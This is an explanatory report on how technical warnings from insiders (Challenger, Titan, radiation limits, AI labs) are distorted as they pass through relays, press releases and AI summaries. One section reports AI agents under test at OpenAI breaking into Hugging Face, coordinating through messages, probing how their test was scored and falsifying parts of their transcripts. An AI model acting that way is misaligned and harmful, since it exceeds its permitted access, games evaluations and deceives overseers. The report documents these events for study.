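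The AEC replied that Gofman and Tamplin had estimated the effects of small doses from those of large ones, and that the whole country could not receive the dose it permitted at the fence of a nuclear plant. In 1968, most plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity permitted in liquids and less than 1 percent of that permitted in gases. Even if everyone had received a hundredth of the permitted dose, Gofman and Tamplin's method would have predicted 320 cases a year, not 32,000. Most radiation experts agreed with the AEC that the plants' actual releases were far less dangerous than the two scientists said.

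Their estimate of 32,000 cancer cases was probably too high even for the full permitted dose. In 1972 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put the likely toll at about 6,000 deaths a year, with a range of 3,000 to 15,000. Cases and deaths aren't directly comparable, since not every cancer is fatal, but 32,000 is still well above the committee's best estimate.

Gofman and Tamplin nevertheless had a reasonable point about the rules. If plants could easily keep their releases to a few percent of the limit, the AEC had little reason to permit so much more. In June 1971, partly to reassure the public and weaken its critics' appeal, it proposed new design standards that would cut the permitted releases by a factor of about 100. Many radiation experts objected. Gofman and Tamplin's warning had changed policy within two years, even though it was exaggerated and much less accurate than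 Boisjoly's, which changed nothing in time.

### Why famous cases make dissenters look right

The table compares all six cases. In most of them, the dissenters were better at identifying a weakness than at predicting exactly how it would cause harm, or how much.

| Case | Warning inside | Employer's response | Who took it outside | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Using it would start an arms race | Held the petition until too late | Nobody before Hiroshima | Right about the timing of the race; main argument untestable |
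| Reactor cooling | Nobody had shown that the system would work | Withheld tests; later held hearings | Campaign group, lawsuit, one scientist who resigned | Methods unreliable, but the system worked in tests |
| BART | Poor work on the train controls | Rejected it and forced out the engineers | Board member and consultant | Controls needed changes; the actual fault was not predicted |
| Challenger | Seals could fail, especially in the cold | Overruled the engineers | Nobody before the accident | Right about the part and the conditions |
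| Titan | Hull not properly tested | Fired Lochridge | Lochridge; industry experts also wrote to Rush | Right about the testing; a different hull failed |
| Radiation limits | Permitted dose could cause 32,000 cancers a year | Disputed it, then proposed tighter standards | The scientists themselves | Estimate too high; real doses far lower |

These cases don't show how often dissenters are right. Challenger and Titan are famous because people died, and hardly anyone would have heard of Lochridge if OceanGate had gone bankrupt in 2022.

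Suppose engineers make 1,000 serious objections, of which 100 are right. Disasters make 50 of the correct objections famous, while only 9 of the 900 mistaken ones are remembered, for other reasons. Anyone who studied only the famous cases might conclude that dissenters are right about 85 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent.

Historians also miss some dissenters who were right. If NASA had postponed Challenger's launch until a warmer day, the shuttle might well have flown safely, and Boisjoly would have looked overcautious. Thiokol could then have redesigned the joint without anyone outside the industry learning his name. When an employer heeds a correct warning and prevents an accident, the warning can be hard to tell from a false alarm.

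Estimating how often dissenters are right would require a record of objections made before anyone knew the outcome, including those that employers accepted and those that came to nothing. Without that record, neither an employer citing Gofman and Tamplin nor a dissenter citing Boisjoly has shown whether a new objection is correct.

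## What happens to a technical claim as outsiders pass it on?

A warning that reaches the public can be wrong for two separate reasons. The person who raised it may have been mistaken, which is a source error, or someone who passed it on may have changed it, which is a relay error. (A relay is one step in which a person or outlet restates a claim received from someone else.)

Mara estimated a 78 percent chance that the model breaks into the simulated power-grid network at least once in ten attempts. Her estimate is wrong if the attempts aren't independent, even if a newspaper quotes it accurately, and finding that error would take another round of tests. A newspaper that wrote that the model can hack the power grid 78 percent of the time would add an error of its own, which anyone with a copy of her memo could find.

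### How often are people who report right?

The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). An employer might mistakenly conclude from that 0.2 percent ratio that whistleblowers are nearly always wrong.

The two prolific individuals from the fiscal 2025 figures also sent more than 14,000 of these tips, and nearly 7,000 the year before, so the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) questioned whether the total was a record. Without those two people, the number of tips fell from about 11,400 to just under 11,000, instead of rising by more than a third.

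An award also requires much more than a correct tip. The tip has to contain original information that helps the SEC win a case above the $1 million threshold, and the whistleblower has to apply. The SEC received only 396 applications that year. Someone who correctly reports a $200,000 fraud will probably get nothing. The SEC says one whistleblower in fiscal 2025 helped its staff understand complicated transactions and saved them a lot of time, but received no payment because the SEC had not collected any money. An award also doesn't prove that everything in the tip was true.

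Internal hotline records come closer to measuring accuracy, because employers usually investigate reports and record whether the evidence supported them. NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for employers, found in its annual benchmarks for the early 2020s that a typical organisation substantiated a little over 40 percent of reports.

Some of the other reports may also have been true. A rate of 42 percent could arise if 70 percent of reports were true and investigators confirmed 60 percent of those, or if only 45 percent were true and investigators confirmed nearly all of them. The employer decides what counts as confirmed, and many hotline reports are about how colleagues treat each other, not about technical risks. An investigator might well close Mara's case as unsubstantiated even if she was right, because nobody broke a rule.

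### Stories passed from person to person

Errors that arise in retelling are easier to study, because researchers can compare each version with the original. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method, called serial reproduction, in *Remembering* (1932). A British participant read a Native American story and later wrote it down from memory, a second participant read that version and did the same, and so on. The story became shorter and more familiar to British readers. Canoes turned into boats, and the ghosts tended to disappear.

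Gordon Allport and Leo Postman used pictures to study retelling in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). One person described a picture to a second, who had not seen it and described it to a third, and so on. About 70 percent of the details disappeared within five or six retellings. The few that survived became more prominent, which Allport and Postman called sharpening. People also changed details to fit their expectations. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while he talked to a Black man, and in more than half of the chains someone eventually said the Black man was holding it.

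*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports the experiment closest to passing on a safety warning. It used 15 chains of up to ten people in Germany. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes at a computer reading six articles about the benefits and dangers of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. The researchers then switched off the computer, and the first person discussed triclosan with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

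In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second conversation and only three reached the last, all three distorted. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the start and then settled at about 20 percent per relay.

Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. The curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data imply that, by the tenth person, alarming statements had fallen by about 76 percent and reassuring ones by about 89 percent. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to drop the reassuring points, while those who were less worried tended to do the opposite. Listeners also moved almost halfway from their initial view towards the one they heard. In computer simulations of this process, a balanced message passed along a chain of worried people soon became alarming.

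The same would presumably happen in reverse among people who trusted the company. But these participants knew nothing about triclosan, spoke from memory and could not look anything up. Reporters and regulators usually have notes, so they should lose less of a claim each time they pass it on.

### Press releases and news stories

Professionals can still distort a claim when they pass it on in writing. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles they described and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. The table shows how often this happened.

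| Exaggeration | Press releases | News, if the press release exaggerated | News, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Stronger claim about humans from a non-human study | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in science news was already in the universities' press releases, though journalists often get the blame. Universities rarely publish a press release without the scientists' approval, so Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible. An insider who simplifies a concern for a reporter could also exaggerate it, and it would then be hard to tell whether the insider or the reporter was at fault.

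The comparison doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated news, because something in the journal articles might have caused the exaggeration in both. But a causal link is likely. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* notes that journalists routinely use press releases without checking the claims enough. There is some evidence that institutions can improve. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports fewer such overstatements after researchers had drawn attention to the problem, although other changes could have contributed.

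### Summaries written by AI

An aide or reporter may now ask an AI model to summarise a long technical document, which adds another step at which a claim can change. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: dropping a limit on who or what a result applied to, turning a past result into a present-tense fact, and turning a finding into a recommendation. In one example, a diabetes drug had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in certain young patients, but the summary called it a safe and effective treatment for young people with the disease.

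Three of the models (ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B) overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, while summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

Newer models still change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite scientific findings and radiology reports, then checked whether the new version sounded more or less certain. Rewriting a scientific finding as news changed its certainty in 44 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the model. In most of the models, increases were 1.5 to 2 times as common as decreases. These rates are rough because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain.

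Belem and colleagues had more success with instructions than Peters and Chin-Yee did. They told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty. With these instructions, the models raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, but they still changed it in around 40 percent of the texts. In another experiment, AI agents had seemed to pass on a message accurately, but *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) found that they did so only when explicitly told to be accurate.

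The same problem affects AI research tools, which read many documents and draw conclusions from them. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett tested seven of these tools in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). At least 22 percent of each tool's conclusions were materially stronger or broader than the cited documents supported, and for Gemini Deep Research the figure was 85 to 93 percent.

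AI models can also pass information along in long chains. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article through 100 AI relays, each told to share the important parts. On average, about 9 of the article's 26 details survived. The city's name always survived, but half of the hedges were gone after one relay.

Relaying a claim can also weaken it. Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested ten texts about artificial sweeteners that made the same points with different degrees of confidence. The cautious texts became more confident and the extreme ones less so, until nearly all sounded moderately sure. A chain like this might tone down a phrase such as Gofman's "legalized murder", but it would also make a tentative warning sound more established than it was. Across the experiments, readers found the relayed versions more credible than the originals but remembered fewer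 facts.

### How quickly qualifiers disappear

Small losses add up as a claim is passed on. Suppose Mara gives a campaigner her 78 percent figure with three qualifiers: the network is a simulation, the model gets ten attempts, and the attempts are independent. The campaigner tells a legislator's aide, the aide briefs a reporter, the reporter writes a story, and another outlet rewrites it. If each of these four relays independently keeps each qualifier with probability 0.8, a given qualifier has about a 41 percent chance of reaching the final story, and all three have about a 7 percent chance of reaching it together.

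| Relays | A given qualifier survives | All three survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.8<sup>4</sup> = 0.41 | 0.41<sup>3</sup> = 0.07 |

The last story therefore has only a 7 percent chance of including all three qualifiers, even though nobody in the chain was especially careless. The retention rate of 0.8 per relay is an assumption, but it matches the steady rate of loss in the triclosan experiment. Allport and Postman found that 70 percent of details were lost over five or six retellings, which also works out to a retention rate of about 0.8 per relay.

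The assumption that qualifiers are lost independently is less realistic, because an editor short of space may cut a sentence that contains all three. If they always survive or disappear together, the chance that all three survive four relays rises from 7 to 41 percent, but the chance of losing all three also rises, from 21 to 59 percent.

People are also more likely to keep some qualifiers than others. Suppose half are so central to the claim that everyone keeps them, while the other half each have a 0.6 chance of surviving each relay. The average survival rate for the first relay is still 0.8, but 56 percent survive four relays, compared with 41 percent if every qualifier had a 0.8 chance each time, because most of the easily dropped ones disappear early. This may partly explain why losses in the experiments were heaviest at the start.

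Sumner and colleagues' results suggest that errors in different news stories are not independent. If ten outlets copy the same press release, they will probably repeat the same exaggeration. A reader who sees the claim in all ten may think ten reporters have checked it, when perhaps none has.

The calculation also assumes that nobody restores a lost qualifier, but the second outlet's reporter can restore all three if they read Mara's memo instead of just rewriting the first story.

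### How intermediaries can improve accuracy

Skilled intermediaries can simplify a claim without exaggerating it. Peters and Chin-Yee also looked at how experts summarized 100 medical articles for other doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in AI summaries of the same articles as in the expert ones. Experts who write for a general audience, or for a university press office, might do worse.

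Some journalists also seem to correct their sources. When a press release contained exaggerated advice, 42 percent of the news stories did not repeat the exaggeration, although some may have left out the advice entirely.

An intermediary can catch a source's errors instead of faithfully repeating them. Suppose a reporter receives 100 claims, of which 30 are true, and publishes only those that a second insider confirms. If the second insider confirms 80 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones, the reporter publishes 24 true claims and 14 false ones. The share of true claims rises from 30 to 63 percent, though the reporter leaves out six true ones. But if the second insider merely heard the claims from the first and believed them, the published claims are no more accurate than the original 100.

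Documents, like the expense records in the German pharmacy case, are often better evidence than a second person, but they are less useful for technical dissent. A reporter could confirm from the test logs that the model succeeded in 14 percent of attempts, but may still not be able to tell whether the attempts were independent.

Asking the employer for comment can also provide missing information. To judge the 78 percent figure, readers need to know why Mara's manager disputes it, and the manager may explain that better than Mara would. But the employer has its own interests, so its answer needs checking too. Asking may also reveal the source's identity.

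### What decides whether a claim gets better or worse

An intermediary who sees only a summary can't restore what the summary left out. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, an AI model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read only the abstract instead of the discussion. Singha Roy and colleagues also found that working with the full documents can reduce exaggeration. But access is not the only thing that matters, since one of the two most careful systems in their study, GPT Luna 5.6, opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited.

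Employers often have good reasons to keep test results confidential, especially results that would help an attacker. But confidentiality also has a drawback for the employer, because outsiders who can't see the results can't correct an exaggerated account of them.

Someone needs the technical skill to know which qualifiers matter. Mara's disagreement with her manager largely depends on the assumption that attempts are independent, which may sound like a technicality. A non-expert can more easily understand that the network is a simulation, and that qualifier is perhaps more likely to be kept.

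Skill is not enough to prevent exaggeration, since scientists approved the exaggerated press releases. Sumner and colleagues blame competition and self-promotion among universities, along with the pressure on journalists to write more in less time. Yet exaggeration didn't clearly increase news coverage. Of the press releases that exaggerated a causal claim, 57 percent led to coverage, compared with 50 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was also no sign that caveats reduced coverage.

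A campaign group may still prefer the strongest version of a claim, as in the reactor cooling dispute, when critics went from doubting an unproven system to demanding a shutdown. A company's press office has the opposite incentive and may say only that the model passed its test. Regulators who will have to prove a claim in court have more reason to get it right. At the SEC, the people who sort tips include lawyers, accountants and market surveillance specialists.

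A claim can be distorted each time someone passes it on, but the distortion doesn't always grow steadily. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase the same text five times, most of the change in scientific findings came with the first paraphrase. In radiology reports, the changes kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the reports sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. Even a short chain can be unreliable, and the first person to restate a concern may affect its accuracy more than all the others.

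**The source may be able to correct mistakes.** Some whistleblowers who received awards from the SEC had met its staff many times, which gave them the chance to clear up misunderstandings. A reporter could also read a technical paragraph back to Mara before publishing it. After publication, she would find it harder to correct a mistake without revealing that she was the source. She might also be tempted to leave an exaggeration alone if it finally made people pay attention.

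The employer can also ask for a correction, but this may confirm the rest of the story. If the employer replied that the model had only broken into a simulated network, it would be admitting that the test took place and that the model had sometimes succeeded.

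## How have concerns from AI labs reached the public, and how accurately?

Unlike Mara's warning, concerns from real AI labs seldom come with a memo that outsiders could check. Staff usually speak privately to an intermediary, so the first public account is already secondhand. In six cases since 2023, enough is on record to compare that account with later ones, and sometimes to tell whether staff had tried internal channels.

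### The calls to Tristan Harris, January 2023

Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology with him, turned what lab staff told them into a talk called "The AI Dilemma". In a version given before OpenAI launched its GPT-4 model in March 2023, transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris told the audience he felt as if it were 1944 and Robert Oppenheimer had phoned from inside the Manhattan Project to ask for help "from the outside". He didn't describe any particular call, but explained that Oppenheimer was a metaphor for many worried people, some of whom worked in the industry and might be in the room.

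By 2026, when Harris was promoting the documentary *The AI Doc*, his story had become more definite. In an April podcast, which The Singju Post (2026) also transcribed, he said that friends who now worked at AI labs had called him in January 2023. As he remembered it, they told him that a huge jump in capabilities was coming, that governments were not ready, and that the race between the companies was out of control, and they wanted him to raise awareness. On the podcast Talk Easy, he again said that people inside some of the labs had called him, and he compared the calls to one from Oppenheimer.

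These accounts don't contradict each other. Harris had good reason to be vague in early 2023, when employers could more easily have worked out who had called him. But the later version attributes words to the callers three years after the event, and nobody else can check them. He also said in 2026 that he and Raskin had "interviewed the top 100 people in AI" in January 2023. That would have required more than three interviews a day, even starting on New Year's Day, so either the number or the month is probably inexact.

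When Harris describes the calls, he doesn't mention whether the callers had first spoken to anyone at work. Doing so might not have helped much, because even if a manager delayed one company's model, no single employer could end a race between several companies.

The callers were right about the jump in capabilities. GPT-4 came out about two months after the calls and passed a simulated bar exam that its predecessor had failed. However, some of the callers may already have seen the model.

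### Do half of AI researchers fear extinction?

Harris also told his audience that half of AI researchers believe humans have at least a 10 percent chance of going extinct because they cannot control AI. He compared this to boarding a plane when half of its engineers think it has a 10 percent chance of crashing.

The number comes from a survey in the summer of 2022 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts invited 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17 percent) replied. It asked only some of the respondents how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell looked up the claim in 2023 and found that 162 people had answered that question, of whom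 81 gave a probability of 10 percent or more.

The figure of 50 percent was correct, but it described 81 of 162 respondents. In a sample that small, chance alone could move the figure by about 8 points in either direction. The low response rate could matter more. If only 30 percent of the researchers who ignored the invitation would have given such a high probability, the share among everyone AI Impacts invited would have been about a third.

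Harris also left out "disempowerment", although a researcher could expect humans to lose control of their future without expecting them to die out. The question specified no time frame, whereas the risk in the plane comparison lasts only for the hours of a flight.

Another group of respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment for any reason, not just through loss of control. Their median answer was 5 percent, compared with 10 percent for the narrower question. The broader event must be at least as likely as the narrower one, so the difference must come from the wording or from who happened to receive which question. Harris could have used the same survey to say that half of AI researchers put the risk at 5 percent or less.

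In a television interview in March 2023, the claim was slightly different: nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. This matches a third question in the survey, which more people had answered. Of those who answered it, 48 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more. A viewer who heard both versions would probably have thought they were the same statistic.

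AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. The median answer to the question about loss of control was again 10 percent, this time from about 660 people. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Harris's "half" therefore had some basis, though it was at the top of the range. The larger survey also makes it unlikely that the earlier result from 81 people was a fluke. It is less useful for judging whether respondents worry more than their colleagues, because only about 15 percent of those invited replied.

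### The letter about Q*, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. He returned five days later, and that same day the news agency Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before his dismissal. According to two unnamed people, the researchers had warned of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters connected the letter with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which some people at OpenAI thought might be a breakthrough. One of Reuters' sources said the letter was one of several grievances behind the dismissal.

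Reuters' reporters had not seen the letter, and the staff who wrote it did not reply to them. The reporters also explained that Q* could so far only do mathematics at the level of a schoolchild, and that researchers were optimistic because it could do this reliably. Readers who saw only the first sentence would have missed how far the system's current abilities were from the danger.

An unnamed source then told The Verge, a technology news site, that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. Both reports could be partly right. Staff may have written a letter that never reached the board, or the board may have received one mostly about something else. Nobody has published the letter, so outsiders have only the accounts of unnamed sources.

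Later evidence supports The Verge's account of Altman's dismissal. A law firm that investigated the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because it was concerned about product safety or the pace of development. Reuters' sources seem to have been more accurate about the technology. In 2024, Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, which led to OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Such models have since become extremely good at mathematics, but that does not show that the researchers were right about a threat to humanity, or even that they described it that strongly.

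If the letter did reach the board, the researchers had used the highest internal channel. The people who spoke to Reuters may not have written the letter, in which case the researchers were in a similar position to the BART engineers, who confided in a board member and then saw their concern in the press.

### "A Right to Warn", June 2024

The thirteen signatories of the 2024 open letter wrote their own text, so its original wording is not in doubt. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Eight had left their companies. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

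The signatories argued that internal channels lacked independence. They wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and how risky they are, but only weak obligations to share it with governments. Confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. Some signatories also feared retaliation, and the usual legal protections would not help if the danger they reported involved nothing illegal.

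The signatories asked for an anonymous process that would take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that staff should use this process, once it existed, before going public, and that companies could protect their trade secrets. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. Neither met the signatories' main condition, because both were part of the company.

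Time covered the letter in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024). The headline is stronger than the letter. The signatories wrote that they did not trust AI companies to share information voluntarily, which is not quite the same as accusing them of hiding particular dangers they know about. They were also writing about AI companies in general, while the headline names the two that had employed them. The summary under the headline is closer to the letter, describing the signatories as current and former employees warning about the dangers of advanced AI.

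### An outside evaluator counts the agents, July and August 2026

Outsiders can also make the record more accurate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. (An agent is a running copy of a model that acts on its own.) The table shows who disclosed what, and when.

| Date | Who | What they made known |
|---|---|---|
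| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken in; nobody knew whose |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible: GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI | The unreleased model was a research prototype; outside investigators were at work |
| 26 August | METR | About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and 700 had joined the attack |
| 26 August | OpenAI | An internal team had seen early signs in late May |

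METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and studies their risks. Its report was *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared.

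The first disclosure, by OpenAI (2026), did not give the number of agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face. After METR published its figures, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that 700 agents had taken part "instead of one or two". OpenAI had never claimed there were only one or two. It had named two models, and Hugging Face had written of "an autonomous AI agent", as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Readers could easily have mistaken two models for two agents. OpenAI's August report did not give a number either, but the company confirmed METR's.

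Wijk and colleagues also corrected two impressions. They estimated that the unreleased model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had named first, for only about 5 percent. In July OpenAI had described the agents as trying to steal the answers to a test, but METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

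The investigators disclosed several limits on their work. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the engagement. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also admitted considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this had affected some of their decisions about the text.

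The investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. It made mistakes, and in one case the investigators had to correct its account because it had not made clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, since the agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of them.

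METR had several of the advantages that help an intermediary improve a claim. Its staff had the skill to understand the records, and when they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set. But METR's findings still changed when a newspaper reported them. The Washington Examiner wrote that the 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, which is about how long the agents' messages lasted. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents stopped on the 12th.

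METR did not investigate how OpenAI had handled the warning signs, and some of the most useful information about that came from OpenAI itself. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It acknowledged that Hugging Face had announced the attack first, but did not say when its own team noticed the activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI did not know about it until Hugging Face published its post. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later provided dates that allowed the two accounts to be compared. The company's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after the post, and staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

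In the same account, OpenAI disclosed that an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. The company was still reviewing why. At least one useful observation therefore failed to reach the people who needed it before the attack, and no one had taken it outside the company.

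### Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X. He had spent three years working on the early stages of training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. He added that executives and senior researchers spoke carefully to the press but expressed fear in private, and that neither company was acting responsibly.

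Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quoted all three in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, an article for the news site Axios. The three statements are similar but not the same.

| Person | Whose belief | What could happen | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | "The people building AI" | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None given |
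| Evan Hubinger | His own | AI kills everyone | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Samuel Marks | "AI developers" | Extinction or something similarly bad | Possibly in the next few years | None given |

VandeHei and Allen summarised this as three researchers warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade", but Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent was for the ten years to 2036. If he thought the risk was spread evenly over that time, it would be only 4 or 5 percent by the end of 2030. He may well think the danger will come early, but he didn't write that.

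The article also contained a caveat that many people left out when they passed on the warning. VandeHei and Allen told readers that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" and that nobody was describing an immediate threat. They thought readers should know about the warnings anyway, because the people giving them could see models that the public could not.

Fortune's headline, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026), turned Coxon's report of what other people believed into a claim of his own. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) put similar words in quotation marks next to his name. The change is small, since Coxon clearly shared the fear, but the two claims need different evidence. Testing whether AI could kill everyone is extremely hard, while a survey or a few leaked emails could test whether senior staff at AI labs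 privately believe it. Hubinger and Marks provided some evidence by confirming the belief under their own names. Two people cannot show how common it is, though, and "the people building AI" could mean most of them or a vocal minority.

Two days after Coxon posted his warning, when it had more than 150 million views, Forlini objected that he had offered no proof or specific examples and had named no project to stop or law to pass. The objection is partly about usefulness, since a regulator cannot investigate a general fear and Anthropic cannot fix a problem that nobody has identified. But more detail might have required Coxon to reveal confidential information, and a person who resigns over a company's whole direction may have no single incident to report.

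By October, some coverage was apparently calling Coxon a whistleblower. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) linked to a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower" who had repeated a warning about AI in testimony. The label is debatable under Near and Miceli's definition. He accused his employers of gambling with people's lives, which is an accusation of immoral conduct, but the only inside information in the passages that news outlets quoted was that colleagues were more afraid than they admitted. "Whistleblower" suggests documents and a hidden offence, so it may lead the public to expect more than he disclosed. None of this coverage reports whether he had raised his concerns inside Anthropic before he left.

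### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, October 2026

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on AI safety. In a statement quoted by CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026), the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct.

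A week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story about OpenAI's newest model to The Information, a technology news site, or telling the press about their dismissal. They said they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang gave different accounts of their firings. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that he wrote that the company had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep the reasoning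 of AI models open to inspection. He said OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it. She later opened a sensitive message by accident, which she says she reported within minutes.

OpenAI disputed this version. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the company's reply that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that the three had clearly violated its policies several times, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

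Much of the dispute depends on how clear the rules were. OpenAI says they were clear, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was still working out its policies at the time. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, had kept his managers informed, and had discussed the work with board members and top executives. If that is right, he had used internal channels throughout. But careful, well-intentioned staff can still share something they should not, and an employer is entitled to decide which documents can be shared outside the company.

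Outsiders can't settle the matter because the most important evidence is not public. OpenAI has not published the rules it applied, the information it believes the three mishandled, or who received it. It may have good reasons, such as protecting former employees' privacy or keeping the information confidential. The three have given their side, but they may not know the whole case against them. They mention a rumour about a board-level memo that OpenAI never raised with them.

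The first news reports simplified the dispute. The ABC News headline presented it as being about AI risks, which OpenAI denied. The article's opening said "the trio" had accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, but further down it correctly attributed that accusation to a post by Balesni.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors (2026), accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for allegedly doing so. The sentence keeps the qualifiers "reportedly" and "allegedly" but makes the three cases sound alike, though the article later mentions Wang's email problem, which had nothing to do with evaluators.

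Fortune filed the article under "Whistleblower", a label that fits badly with the researchers' defence that talking to outsiders was part of their job. They do not claim to have gone around their employer to expose it. This is the authorised contact with an outside evaluator described earlier, and the case shows how quickly an employer and its staff can come to disagree about where the authorisation ended.

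### Two dozen unnamed sources, November 2026

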